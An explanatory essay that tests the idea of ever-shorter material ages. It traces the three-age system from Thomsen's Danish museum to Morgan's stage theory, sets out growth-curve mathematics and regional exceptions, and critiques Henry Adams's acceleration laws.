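# Whether technological history follows accelerating material eras

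## What a material age is, and what speeding up means

A material age is a period of the past named after the material of its main tools, such as the Bronze Age. Stone, bronze and iron make up the three-age system, which archaeologists of Europe, the Mediterranean and the Near East still use to divide prehistory. Outside archaeology, these ages usually begin a longer, more familiar account of history, in which each age is shorter than the last. In this account, humans and their ancestors relied on stone for more than three million years. Bronze then lasted about two thousand years, from roughly 3300 to 1200 BC in the Near East, and iron lasted less. Steam, electricity and computing followed, each for a shorter time, and the next age should come even sooner.

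Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), an essay by Max Roser, traces much of this history on an illustrated timeline. It starts with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, and control of fire comes 2.4 million years later. Several thousand years separate farming, writing and the wheel from one another. After 1800 the inventions are so close together that Roser had to stretch the scale to fit them in. Whole ages also get shorter. Doncaster, in *Archaeological ages*, gives about 3 million years to the Lower Palaeolithic (the oldest part of the Stone Age), 250,000 to the Middle Palaeolithic and only about 700 to the Iron Age.

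Few people would quarrel much with those dates. But the story runs together four separate claims:

1. History divides by material, so the main material of a society's tools is a good way to cut the past into periods.
2. The eras shorten.
3. They shorten by a rule, and the rule forecasts when the next era will come.
4. Intelligence is one more item in the series, and thinking machines will follow silicon much as iron followed bronze.

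One can accept any of these claims and reject the next. Denmark, where the Copenhagen curator C. J. Thomsen developed the three-age system, illustrates this for the first two. The National Museum of Denmark's *Danish Prehistory*, a guide to the collection, dates the Stone Age to 12,500–1700 BC, the Bronze Age to 1700–500 BC and the Iron Age to 500 BC–AD 800. The ages therefore lasted 10,800, 1,200 and 1,300 years. The finds can be sorted by material, but the ages don't get steadily shorter, since the Iron Age was slightly longer than the Bronze Age.

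Although people never stopped using iron, archaeologists usually end the Iron Age, by convention, where written history takes over. In the Near East that means the Achaemenid Empire of the sixth century BC, and in Scandinavia the start of the Viking Age. An Iron Age of 700 years is therefore roughly the time between the arrival of iron and the arrival of written records.

The third claim needs a rule as well as a trend. Suppose an observer in 500 BC knew the first two Danish figures and noticed that bronze had lasted one ninth as long as stone. Applying the same ratio again, the observer would have given iron about 130 years. The choice of starting point can change such a forecast greatly. If the observer had counted stone from the first African tools, 3.3 million years ago, the forecast would have been about five months. Two lengths are a poor basis for any rule, but lists of eras are rarely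 long.

Roser's essay contains both the fourth claim and the main reason to doubt it. Artificial intelligence appears near the end of the timeline, as the latest in a long line of inventions. But Roser also calls intelligence "the main driver of innovation itself", which would make it the cause of all those inventions. A change in intelligence therefore need not behave like one more invention. The idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which smarter minds design still smarter minds, is based on that possibility.

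### What a period label is for

A label such as "Bronze Age" can do several jobs, and doing one of them well is little evidence that it does the others.

The simplest use of a material age is to sort objects. A curator with unlabelled axes can still put the stone ones on one shelf and the bronze ones on another. *It's about time* (Rabinowitz, 2014) similarly describes periods as conventional divisions for grouping the art, remains and events of the ancient world.

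Sorting objects by material can help date them once excavators know which kinds of object are found together and which layers lie beneath which. The dates vary by region. Bronze tools indicate a date of roughly 3300 BC or later in the Near East, but 1700 BC or later in Denmark. Material alone can also mislead. Sorting by material would group the Hindsgavl dagger, a masterpiece of flint work from the Danish island of Funen, with tools thousands of years older. But its makers were copying metal daggers from elsewhere in Europe, and daggers of this type belong to the end of the Danish Stone Age.

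Labels can also be used to rank societies, but this requires much stronger support. Calling a living people "Stone Age" implies that they are at a stage everyone else has already passed through. This assumes a stage theory, the claim that all societies pass through the same steps in the same order, which is false. Much of sub-Saharan Africa went from stone to iron with no Bronze Age in between, and in maritime Southeast Asia bronze and iron arrived at about the same time. These exceptions undermine the ranking, but a museum can still use the labels to sort Danish artifacts because that doesn't require other regions to have followed the same sequence.

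The most ambitious use of a material age is to explain social change by claiming that the new material created the new society. Such an explanation has to include where the material came from, as Denmark again shows. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *The Bronze Age*, bronze was imported, so weapons and tools depended on connections with distant parts of Europe, and the elite were buried with fine bronze gifts. Around 500 BC people began to extract iron from local deposits. The museum's *The Early Iron Age* notes that iron was the stronger metal, but also that people no longer depended on faraway suppliers. So even if metal did change Danish society, its hardness may have mattered less than its source, and the name of the age doesn't settle which mattered more.

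### Three growth curves

Claims about speeding up need some quantity $N$ that speeds up, whether people, output or inventions. Three curves cover most of the arguments, and Yakovenko (2025) sets out all three in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* while fitting curves to world population.

**Exponential growth** is growth at a constant percentage rate $r$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad N(t) = N_0e^{rt}$$

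Every doubling takes the same time, $\ln 2 / r$, which is about 35 years at 2 percent a year.

**Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that rises in proportion to $N$ itself:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{C}, \qquad N(t) = \frac{C}{t_s - t}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $t_s$ is a date. As $t$ approaches $t_s$ the denominator goes to zero and $N$ goes to infinity.

**Logistic growth** starts out like an exponential and then slows towards a ceiling $K$:

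$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right), \qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

where $t_m$ is the time at which $N$ reaches half of $K$. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, illustrate it with the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800. At first the flock grew as if food were unlimited. Then competition for grass slowed it down, until the number of sheep levelled off.

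In this example, all three curves start at $N = 1$. The exponential doubles every 100 years. The hyperbola's first doubling also takes 100 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The logistic curve has the same $r$ as the exponential and a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
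| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 175 | 3.36 | 8.00 | 2.72 |
| 199 | 3.97 | 200 | 3.06 |
| 200 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | no value | 9.91 |

The hyperbolic column uses the formula with $C = 200$ and $t_s = 200$. Its doublings take 100 years, then 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before year 200, so infinitely many fit into two centuries, and $N$ passes every finite level before year 200. The exponential doubles at equal intervals, so it gets very large but remains finite in every year.

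At year 50 the hyperbola is the lowest of the three. Sornette and Cauwels note that hyperbolic growth generally follows a gentler slope than exponential growth for most of its course and overtakes it only towards the end. In their example, a population of two starts growing at 2 percent a year, and the rate doubles whenever the population does. The population becomes infinite after 69.3 years, but seven weeks before that it is still only 1,024. It is hard to tell which of the three curves is which from early data with the usual errors.

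Steps can keep getting shorter for ever without leading to an end date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) works out how quickly they must shorten to produce one. Suppose the first step takes 100 years, the second 100/2, the third 100/3 and so on. Each step is shorter than the one before, and the lengths approach zero, but the first four steps already take 208 years, and the total eventually passes any limit. By year 1,000, more than twelve thousand steps have gone by. For there to be an end date, the lengths have to shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of the step, though $1/n^{1.01}$ is fast enough. If there is a shortest time that a step can take, there is no end date. The second claim could therefore be true of all of history, past and future, without supporting a countdown.

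### Two senses of "accelerating"

In the table's exponential column, the first century adds 1 to the total, the second adds 2, and the third would add 4, while the growth rate stays at about 0.7 percent a year. Exponential growth therefore accelerates if measured by the amount added each year, but not if measured by the percentage rate. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises too. In the example it is 0.5 percent a year at the start, 1 percent at year 100 and 4 percent at year 175. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) adds that this rate climbs smoothly along the entire curve. A hyperbola has no date at which it takes off, even if the rise looks sudden on a chart.

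The difference matters for material ages because the length of an era depends on what has to happen before it ends. If an era ends when the stock of inventions has doubled, exponential growth gives eras of equal length, and shorter eras are a sign of faster-than-exponential growth. If an era instead ends when one more major invention joins the stock, eras get shorter even at a constant percentage growth rate. For example, if the stock doubles every century, going from one invention to two takes 100 years, from two to three 58 years, from three to four 42 and from four to five 32. These lengths shrink roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inventions, which is too slow for the eras to converge on an end date. Ordinary exponential growth would therefore produce a timeline like Roser's, with inventions packed ever more tightly towards the present. Such a timeline may be evidence of acceleration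 in amount, but showing acceleration in the stronger sense would require a measured growth rate.

The usual explanation for why a stock of tools feeds its own growth begins with cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. A larger stock offers more to build on. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) model this process as recombining old things into new ones. A stock of $M$ elements allows $2^M - 1$ combinations, counting single elements, so ten tools allow 1,023 and eleven allow 2,047. Most combinations are presumably useless, and in some versions of the model the larger ones succeed less often, but growth is still faster than any exponential. The model reaches infinity at a finite date if time runs continuously, but stays finite at every step if time runs in steps. Because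 real inventions are countable, Bellina and colleagues urge caution about reading singularities into historical data.

The word "singularity" has different meanings in mathematics and in writing about technology. In mathematics, it is the date $t_s$ in the hyperbolic formula, where $N$ becomes infinite. In writing about technology, it is a predicted point at which change becomes too fast or too strange to forecast, though writers define it differently. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares the arrival of superintelligence to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. This comparison doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to actually happen, and takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before $t_s$. Ord also notes that even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most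 closely associated with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely.

A discontinuity is a change that past trends would not have predicted because the cause behind the trend has changed. Yakovenko's population curves offer an example. One curve fits the estimates from 10,000 BC to about 1700. It is nearly exponential until about 3000 BC and grows faster than an exponential after that. Extended to the present, it gives about 0.8 billion people, while the actual number is about 8 billion. Yakovenko puts the change of regime at around 1693 and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels, neither of which was visible in the earlier numbers. By contrast, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who first fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, assumed that a single curve covered the whole record.

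## Stone, bronze and iron ages: from museum order to world history

The idea that bronze came before iron is ancient. Around 700 BC, the Greek poet Hesiod described five successive generations in *Works and Days*: gold, silver, bronze, heroes and iron. Gold and silver stood for the people's worth, and the generations mostly got worse. Hesiod wished he had not been born into the fifth. But the bronze generation fought and worked with actual bronze, since there was no iron yet. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius described progress instead. In his account, people fought first with hands, nails and teeth, then with stones and branches, then with bronze, and finally with iron.

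Lucretius's order of stone, bronze and iron was right for much of the Mediterranean world, but nobody could use it to date a particular axe. In 1806 the Danish antiquary Rasmus Nyerup complained that Denmark's pre-Christian past "hangs before us as if in a thick fog" (quoted in Rowley-Conwy, *The Three Age System in English*). The historian P. F. Suhm had tried to calculate dates from the Bible. He put Noah's Flood in 2348 BC and the Tower of Babel 101 years later. Ararat, where the Ark landed, was 90 German miles from Babel, so he inferred that people had spread 90 miles every 101 years and would have reached Jutland in 1267 BC.

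### How Thomsen sorted the collection

C. J. Thomsen, a merchant's son with business training and a passion for collecting, took unpaid charge of a royal commission's antiquities in Copenhagen in 1816 and opened them to the public as a museum in 1819. In a letter of 1825, he called the sequence of stone, then copper, then iron an "old idea" that seemed ever more firmly established for Scandinavia. He added a way of checking the idea against objects.

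The most useful evidence came from closed finds, which are groups of objects that people buried together and nobody disturbed afterwards, such as the contents of a single grave. If one grave holds a sword and a certain type of brooch, and another holds the same type of brooch and a certain type of pot, the sword and the pot probably belong to the same period, even if they were never found together. With enough of these links, a curator can sort a whole collection into groups of objects that were in use at about the same time. Thomsen found that the groups differed in the material of their cutting tools. Some had stone and no metal, some had bronze and no iron, and some had iron.

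Form and decoration extended the method to objects whose material did not identify their period. Potters used clay in all three periods, for example, but a pot could be grouped with bronze ornaments that had the same pattern. In his guide of 1836, *Ledetraad til Nordisk Oldkyndighed*, Thomsen observed that Bronze Age decoration was fully developed and seldom changed. By comparing this text with the English edition of 1848, Rowley-Conwy shows that a translator added the claim that this decoration would usually identify Bronze Age articles "with tolerable certainty".

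Closed finds show which objects belong together, but the same links would fit a sequence that ran backwards, from iron to stone. Establishing the direction requires other evidence, such as layers in the ground or an import of known date.

Historians disagree about how much Thomsen relied on find contexts. Eskildsen (2019), in *Christian Jürgensen Thomsen (1788–1865)*, argues that he paid them little attention and mainly compared long series of objects by material, form and everyday function. The guide even lists the Golden Horns of Gallehus, central to the Danish Romantic imagination, with drinking vessels among the household tools. Linda Hall Library's *Christian Thomsen* (2021) takes a similar view of the displays Thomsen arranged in Christiansborg Castle from 1832. But his letters suggest that he valued find contexts. In 1821 he told a fellow scholar that nothing was more important than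 pointing out how little attention antiquaries had paid to which objects lay together.

The guide may be a poor record of how Thomsen worked. According to Rowley-Conwy, Thomsen thought he was expanding a 13-page pamphlet of instructions for dealing with finds, which had gone out to Danish schoolteachers in 1831, so he shortened and simplified his more academic 1832 account of stone tools. He was unhappy when the guide appeared with a grander essay on Old Norse literature in front of his own, and he never published a fuller version.

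In *Cursory View of the Monuments and Antiquities of the North* (1848), the English edition of his guide, Thomsen concedes that remains without writing may fail "to fix a series of dates". The three-age system was a relative chronology, which puts things in order without giving their age in years. Thomsen suggested that the Danish Iron Age began roughly in the time of Julius Caesar, and he left the beginnings of the other two ages open.

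### Worsaae and the test by excavation

Danish burial mounds often contain burials from different periods. In an undisturbed mound the lowest burial is the oldest, so if Thomsen was right, graves with stone tools should lie beneath graves with bronze, and graves with bronze beneath graves with iron. A single undisturbed mound with the reverse order would have been a serious problem for him. Excavation could therefore test the museum's arrangement, most of which Thomsen had worked out indoors.

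J. J. A. Worsaae, Thomsen's younger colleague, usually gets the credit for this test. He published a mound with the expected layers in 1841, and his 1843 book *Danmarks Oldtid* went through the burial monuments period by period. Rowley-Conwy thinks he only partly deserves the credit. Thomsen had described such a mound in 1837, members of the Royal Society of Northern Antiquaries heard about another in the Duchy of Lauenburg in January 1840, and Worsaae himself remarked in 1841 that excavators had already seen this quite often. The case for the three-age system therefore didn't depend on one excavator, since several people had found the same order in different places.

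A second test came from botany. The naturalist J. J. S. Steenstrup studied the tree trunks in Danish peat bogs and found that aspen, pine, oak and alder had succeeded one another before the beech forests of historical times. In 1837 he reported human tools from the oak layer. He couldn't see how one kind of forest could replace another in much less than 2,000 years, which made the oak layer at least 4,000 or 5,000 years old. Historians allowed far less time for people in Denmark, which may be why Steenstrup's later papers treated the tools in the oak layer as only a possibility. His first report was right, and he later found stone tools in the still older pine layer.

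Scholars revised the dates of the ages much more than their order. Sven Nilsson, a Swedish zoologist, estimated in 1835 that people had lived in Scandinavia for about 3,000 years, and Worsaae made a similar estimate in 1843. The National Museum of Denmark now dates the start of the Stone Age to 12,500 BC. In 1841 Worsaae dated the start of the Danish Iron Age to the eighth or ninth century AD, which is about when scholars now say it ended. He defended that date until Roman objects turned up in Iron Age contexts, but he had still placed the Bronze Age before the Iron Age. A sequence can be correct even when the lengths of its periods are wrong by more than a thousand years, and any claim about acceleration depends on those lengths.

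### From a chronology to a ladder

Scandinavian archaeologists accepted the three ages with little argument. In Britain and Ireland the dispute lasted into the 1870s, as Rowley-Conwy (2007) describes in *From Genesis to Prehistory*. By then the scheme had also grown from a way to date Danish artifacts into an account of world history.

The change had started in Copenhagen. Thomsen speculated that Stone Age Scandinavians must have resembled "savage" peoples elsewhere, and he displayed objects from the South Pacific next to prehistoric Scandinavian ones. Eskildsen doubts that Thomsen gave these comparisons a racial meaning, but many of Thomsen's contemporaries took the three ages as scientific support for racist theory and colonial rule. Nilsson combined the stone tools with the idea, from eighteenth-century Scottish and French writers, that every society moves from hunting to herding, then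 to settled farming, and finally to the modern state. This gave both the tools and the people who still used them a place in the series.

John Lubbock, an English banker and naturalist who later became Lord Avebury, divided the Stone Age in two in his 1865 book *Prehistoric Times*. In the Palaeolithic, people shared Europe with the mammoth, the cave bear and the woolly rhinoceros. In the Neolithic, those animals were gone and people made polished tools. Stone was the main surviving material from both periods, so Lubbock had to distinguish them by extinct animals and methods of manufacture. He also explained why bronze, an alloy, could have come into use before iron. Iron ore is more common than copper ore, but copper sometimes occurs as pure metal that needs only hammering, and bronze is easy to cast. Early iron weapons also copied the shapes of bronze ones, which supported this order.

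Lubbock applied the four periods only to Europe "for the present", even in the seventh edition of *Prehistoric Times* (Avebury, 1913), though he thought they would probably extend to the neighbouring parts of Asia and Africa. He also warned that stone weapons remained in use through the Bronze Age and into the Iron Age. But the same book includes three chapters on "modern savages" as a guide to how early Europeans lived, and its introduction describes the people of Tierra del Fuego and the Andaman Islands as still, or until very recently, in an Age of Stone.

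Lewis H. Morgan, an American lawyer and anthropologist, dropped the caution. Morgan, in *Ancient Society* (1877), held that the career of mankind had been "essentially one", and that American Indian societies therefore showed Europeans what their own remote ancestors had been like. He divided that career into savagery, barbarism and civilization, with seven steps in all:

| Morgan's step | What begins it | Morgan's examples |
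|---|---|---|
| Lower savagery | The first humans | None surviving |
| Middle savagery | Eating fish and using fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
| Upper savagery | Bow and arrow | Athapascans of the Hudson's Bay Territory |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois, Cherokee |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals; in the Americas, irrigation and building in adobe or stone | Peoples of Mexico and Peru |
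| Upper barbarism | Iron smelting | Greeks of Homer's time |
| Civilization | Alphabet and written literature | Ancient and modern civilized nations |

Morgan's stage theory, the best known of the century, used only one of Thomsen's two metals, iron, to begin a step. Morgan thought the Danish ages would remain useful for classifying ancient objects but overlapped too much to serve as separate periods of society. Iron smelting had created an epoch, he wrote, and "we could scarcely date another from the production of bronze".

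Morgan, however, made very large claims for iron. He called its production "the event of events in human experience". He thought that it had won nine-tenths of the battle for civilization, and that without it mankind would still have been in barbarism in his own day. He thought it likely that the process had been invented only once. In his view, the peoples of Mexico and Peru needed only this invention to reach the next stage.

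Some of Morgan's own examples fit his scheme poorly. The ancient Britons had iron, which should have put them in upper barbarism, but he placed them a step lower because he thought their institutions were less advanced than their tools. He accepted hieroglyphs carved on stone as an equivalent of the alphabet, which should have made the Maya civilized, since they had carved them for centuries. But he put the peoples of Central America two steps lower, in line with their lack of iron.

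*Ancient Society* also contains an early version of the claim that eras get shorter. Morgan argued that every piece of knowledge helps people acquire more, so progress must be "essentially geometrical", meaning roughly exponential. He then assumed that humans had existed for 100,000 years and assigned at least 60,000 of them to savagery, 20,000 to lower barbarism, 15,000 to middle and upper barbarism together, and 5,000 to civilization. These figures are not evidence of acceleration, because Morgan had no dates for the earlier periods and derived their lengths from his assumption that progress was geometrical.

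### Where the sequence fails

One region that skips a step is enough to refute a stage theory, and there are several.

Most of sub-Saharan Africa worked iron before bronze, the reverse of the usual order. According to *Origins and Development of Africa's Preindustrial Mining and Metallurgy*, metalworking began in West, East and Central Africa sometime between 800 and 400 BC, and in southern Africa only when farmers arrived early in the first millennium AD. Some communities in what are now Mauritania and Niger worked copper early on, but iron was the first metal in most of the region. Bronze and gold followed almost a thousand years later, with the Islamic trade across the Sahara and along the Indian Ocean coast.

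Archaeologists still argue about whether Africans south of the Sahara invented iron smelting or learned it from elsewhere. The French archaeologist Gérard Quéchon, who obtained very early dates from the Termit Massif in Niger, finds local invention convincing, "indisputably, in the present state of knowledge". *Did They or Didn't They Invent It?* (2014) quotes this among several recent statements that treat local invention as settled. Sceptics object that smelters may have burned wood that was already old, which would make a furnace look older than it is. Radiocarbon dating is also unusually imprecise for the centuries that matter most, because atmospheric radiocarbon levels fluctuated between about 800 and 400 BC, and samples several centuries apart can give nearly the same result.

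New excavations have added good evidence about how people worked, but haven't settled the dispute. The University of Geneva's *Tracking the footsteps of West Africa's prehistoric metalworkers* (2026) describes a well-preserved iron workshop excavated in eastern Senegal, which opened in the fourth century BC and was used for nearly eight centuries. The university dates the beginning of African ironworking to at least 3,000 years ago, somewhat earlier than 800 BC, and calls its origins "largely unclear".

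Stage theory fails whichever side is right, because Africans either invented iron smelting without a Bronze Age or learned it from neighbours and joined the sequence halfway, and a universal order of steps allows neither. The dispute can still decide a weaker claim, that people who develop metalworking without outside help must master copper before iron. We would expect this order for technical reasons. Copper melts at 1,085°C and iron at 1,538°C, and early smelters couldn't melt iron, so they had to hammer it out of a spongy lump. If Africans invented iron smelting with no earlier experience of copper, the weaker claim is false as well.

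Iron also did not have the effects that Morgan expected. In *Invention and innovation in African iron-smelting technologies*, Killick finds plenty of evidence that African smelters kept inventing new techniques, contrary to the European view that the region stood still until colonization. He argues that very low population densities ruled out innovations in mass production and transport. The extent to which iron changed a society therefore depended partly on its population density.

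In the islands of Indonesia and the Philippines, bronze and iron arrived at about the same time, in the last few centuries BC, so archaeologists there often speak of a single Early Metal Age. On the nearby mainland, in what is now Thailand, bronze came several centuries before iron. The two areas were in contact, and a plausible explanation is that the islanders began to acquire metal when traders already had both kinds to offer. A region that borrows technologies gets whatever its neighbours have at the time, so it need not acquire them in the same order.

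No American society smelted iron before Europeans came. The Inca made bronze and governed an empire that stretched about 4,000 kilometres along the Andes. The builders of Teotihuacan, a great city in Mexico, used stone tools. Metalworking began in Mexico only around the seventh century AD, when the city was already past its peak. Classifying societies by material would put Teotihuacan in the same stage as mammoth hunters or the first farmers.

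A tool's material can also mislead us about how it was made. In North America, people near Lake Superior hammered natural copper into axes and bracelets, and Greenland Inuit made knives from natural iron. Avebury noted that both groups treated metal as a kind of stone that they could beat into shape. Judged only by the material of their knives, the Inuit would belong to the Iron Age, although they had never smelted ore.

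### The wood that didn't survive

The first of the three ages is problematic even in Europe, because its name partly reflects which materials survived. Stone lasts in the ground and wood almost never does. *A double-pointed wooden throwing stick from Schöningen, Germany* counts wood among the most under-represented materials that people used in the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. According to *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon*, wear on stone tools shows that people were working wood 1.5 to 2 million years ago. The oldest known wooden object is about 780,000 years old, so at least the first 700,000 years of woodworking have left no known wooden objects.

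The exceptions come from places that stayed wet. In *Evidence for the earliest structural use of wood*, Barham, Duller and colleagues (2023) describe two logs from Kalambo Falls in Zambia that were joined at least 476,000 years ago. The upper log is 1.4 metres long and has a notch cut across it to fit over the trunk beneath. Both have chopping and scraping marks. The builders may have wanted a platform, a walkway or the base of a dwelling above the wet ground. Nobody has found anything else like it from the Palaeolithic in Africa or Eurasia. A single site can't show whether people very rarely built such structures or whether the structures very rarely survive.

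The best-known wooden weapons of the Stone Age come from Schöningen, an open-cast coal mine in northern Germany, where archaeologists found nine spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks with the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. For years these finds were the classic evidence of skilled hunting 400,000 years ago. Later estimates reduced the age to 300,000. Both figures depended on matching the layers in the mine to the known sequence of ice ages. In *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (2025), Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues instead dated fossils from the spear layer itself, using the small lids with which freshwater snails close their shells. After a snail dies, amino acids in its lid slowly change from a left-handed to a right-handed form, so the ratio of right-handed to left-handed forms rises with age. The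 Schöningen ratios were close to those from a site in Copenhagen that belongs to the second-to-last warm period, which makes the spears about 200,000 years old.

Losses of this kind can make invention appear to speed up when it doesn't. Suppose people steadily invented ten new wooden tools every 100,000 years, and each further 100,000 years in the ground destroyed half of those that remained. Archaeologists would then know of ten tools from the latest period, five from the one before, and two or three from the one before that, so the rate of invention would seem to double every 100,000 years. Real survival depends on waterlogging and luck, so the actual pattern won't be this smooth. Stone tools hardly decay, and they too changed very slowly for most of their history, so this bias explains only part of the apparent acceleration.

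Archaeologists also have only a small and uneven sample of bronze and iron, although far more metal than wood survives. Iron rusts, and smiths melted down old bronze to make new objects, so most surviving bronze comes from graves and hoards, where people deliberately put it out of use.

### What the labels are still good for

The exceptions count against Morgan's extension of the three ages. Thomsen's order for Scandinavian finds has to work only in its own region.

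Thomsen's sequence does work in Denmark, and modern dating methods that don't rely on tool types support it. For example, tree rings in the oak coffin of the Egtved Girl, a young woman buried with a bronze disc on her belt, show that the tree was felled in about 1370 BC, well inside the museum's Bronze Age of 1700 to 500 BC. Such dates confirm that the groups Thomsen separated follow one another in time. The Danish transition from bronze to iron, around 500 BC, is harder to date precisely because it falls in a period for which radiocarbon dating is imprecise. The same problem affects dates for the beginnings of African iron, since the atmosphere spread the fluctuation in radiocarbon around the world.

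An archaeologist who writes "Bronze Age" also has to name the region, because bronze came into use about 1,600 years later in Denmark than in the Near East, and iron about 700 years later.

Unlike the earlier boundaries, the end of the Iron Age depends on written history rather than a new material. In Britain it comes with the Roman conquest, which began in AD 43, and in Denmark around AD 800. Archaeologists therefore class a knife from AD 300 as Roman if it comes from London and Iron Age if it comes from Jutland, even if both are made of the same metal in the same way. In southern Africa, textbooks extend the Iron Age into the nineteenth century. Morgan's scheme makes the same change of criterion, beginning upper barbarism with iron and ending it with writing.

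### Two changes of material

The classic sequence therefore contains only two changes of material, from stone to bronze and from bronze to iron. The only interval between them is the Bronze Age, which lasted about 2,100 years in the Near East and 1,200 in Denmark. A claim that the intervals between new materials are getting shorter requires at least two intervals to compare.

The Stone Age and the Iron Age are usually counted as well to provide more period lengths, but neither runs from one new material to the next. The Stone Age begins with the oldest stone tool anyone has found, or in Denmark with the first people to move in after the ice, and the Iron Age ends when written records begin. If the Iron Age has to last until another material replaces iron, it is still going on and is already longer than the Bronze Age was.

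Dividing the ages more finely still doesn't show acceleration. Lubbock's division of the Stone Age into Palaeolithic and Neolithic adds a boundary but no new material. Many archaeologists also place a Copper Age between stone and bronze, which does add a material. In the southern Levant, the Copper Age is usually dated from around 4500 BC, about 1,200 years before the Bronze Age begins in 3300 BC. The Bronze Age then lasts about 2,100 years, so the intervals get longer when copper is included.

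Even if the three ages became successively shorter, that would prove little, because three lengths in random order fall from longest to shortest one time in six. A longer series would be more convincing, but it would have to continue past iron, where writers usually change the criterion again. The American historian Lewis Mumford, for example, defined his later phases by their sources of power as well as their materials.

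## Laws of acceleration from Henry Adams to Alvin Toffler

In the twentieth century several writers tried to turn the impression that history was speeding up into something like a law. Some had dated measurements, some had a mechanism to explain why one invention should bring the next one sooner, and others had mainly a comparison that made the acceleration easy to picture. Such a comparison can't show that change has accelerated, and a trend without a mechanism gives little reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

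### Coal and the ten-year doubling

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power the world obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which by 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as they had in 1840. Six doublings multiply power by 64, so on his figures the tonnage grew only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

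Adams applied the same rate to ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean for a small sum, and halving that figure every decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835. The arithmetic is correct, but Adams didn't compare the result with the engines of an actual ship, so it doesn't test the rule.

Anything that doubles every ten years grows at a constant rate of about 7 percent a year, so only the amount added each year increases. To show that the percentage rate had risen too, Adams needed evidence of slower doubling in earlier centuries, but he thought statisticians could go back no further than 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and thought the choice hardly mattered once the reader accepted that there was acceleration. Finally he proposed a law of squares, in which the force attracting the human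 mind in one century is the square of the force in the century before, and conceded that "any other formula would do as well".

Adams also overstated his totals. He wrote that the forces at society's command had increased a thousand times or more since 1800. That would take ten doublings, but at one per decade, only eight fit between 1820 and 1900, which is a 256-fold increase.

At the same pace, power would have grown another thousandfold by 2000, and Adams did expect Americans of that year to control unlimited power. The coal figures described the sixty years before 1900 reasonably well, but they were a poor guide to the twentieth century, when world energy use grew roughly tenfold. More efficient engines can't account for the remaining factor of a hundred, because the engines of 1900 already turned more than 1 percent of their fuel's energy into work, and a hundredfold improvement would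 have put them above 100 percent.

### The Rule of Phase and the year 1921

Adams set out a much steeper rule in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he wrote in 1909. His brother Brooks first published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* in November 1919, the year after Adams died (Adams, 1919). The American physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out how substances change phase, as when ice melts or water boils. Adams proposed to treat human thought as a substance that also changes phase abruptly at critical points. He replaced pressure with "attraction" and temperature with "acceleration", and left it to physicists to find values for both.

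Adams first compared thought to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it in a few hours and flew back the way it had come. He found the comparison flawed because it implied that thought had already passed its closest approach and was slowing down, and because the comet gained speed far more slowly than society had. He therefore switched to electricity, and to a law of squares under which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

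Adams's calculation starts from a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600, around the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900. Squaring 300 gives 90,000 years for the Religious Phase that came before. The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, so an Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of that is about 4.2, so an Ethereal Phase would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. After that he could imagine either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces. The book came out two years after the predicted end of the Electric Phase.

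Apart from the rounding, these sums are right, but small changes to the inputs move the end date a long way. Adams noted that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025. He was right, since the square root of 400 is 20 and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. He called the difference negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase, but the end comes a century later. He also considered closing the Mechanical Phase in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but didn't work out the result. A phase of 270 years leads to one of 16.4 and another of 4.1, so thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

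A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months or three centuries, and each gives a different future:

| Unit for the square root | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years (Adams's choice) | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 54.8 years | 23.4 years | 1978 |
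| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

Nothing in history or physics makes the year the right unit for human thought. The rule also doesn't produce an end date by itself. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so the phases after 1921 would last about 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on, never falling below one year, and their total length would have no limit. Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase because he took it to mean thought about pure mathematics and metaphysics, and he couldn't conceive of anything beyond that.

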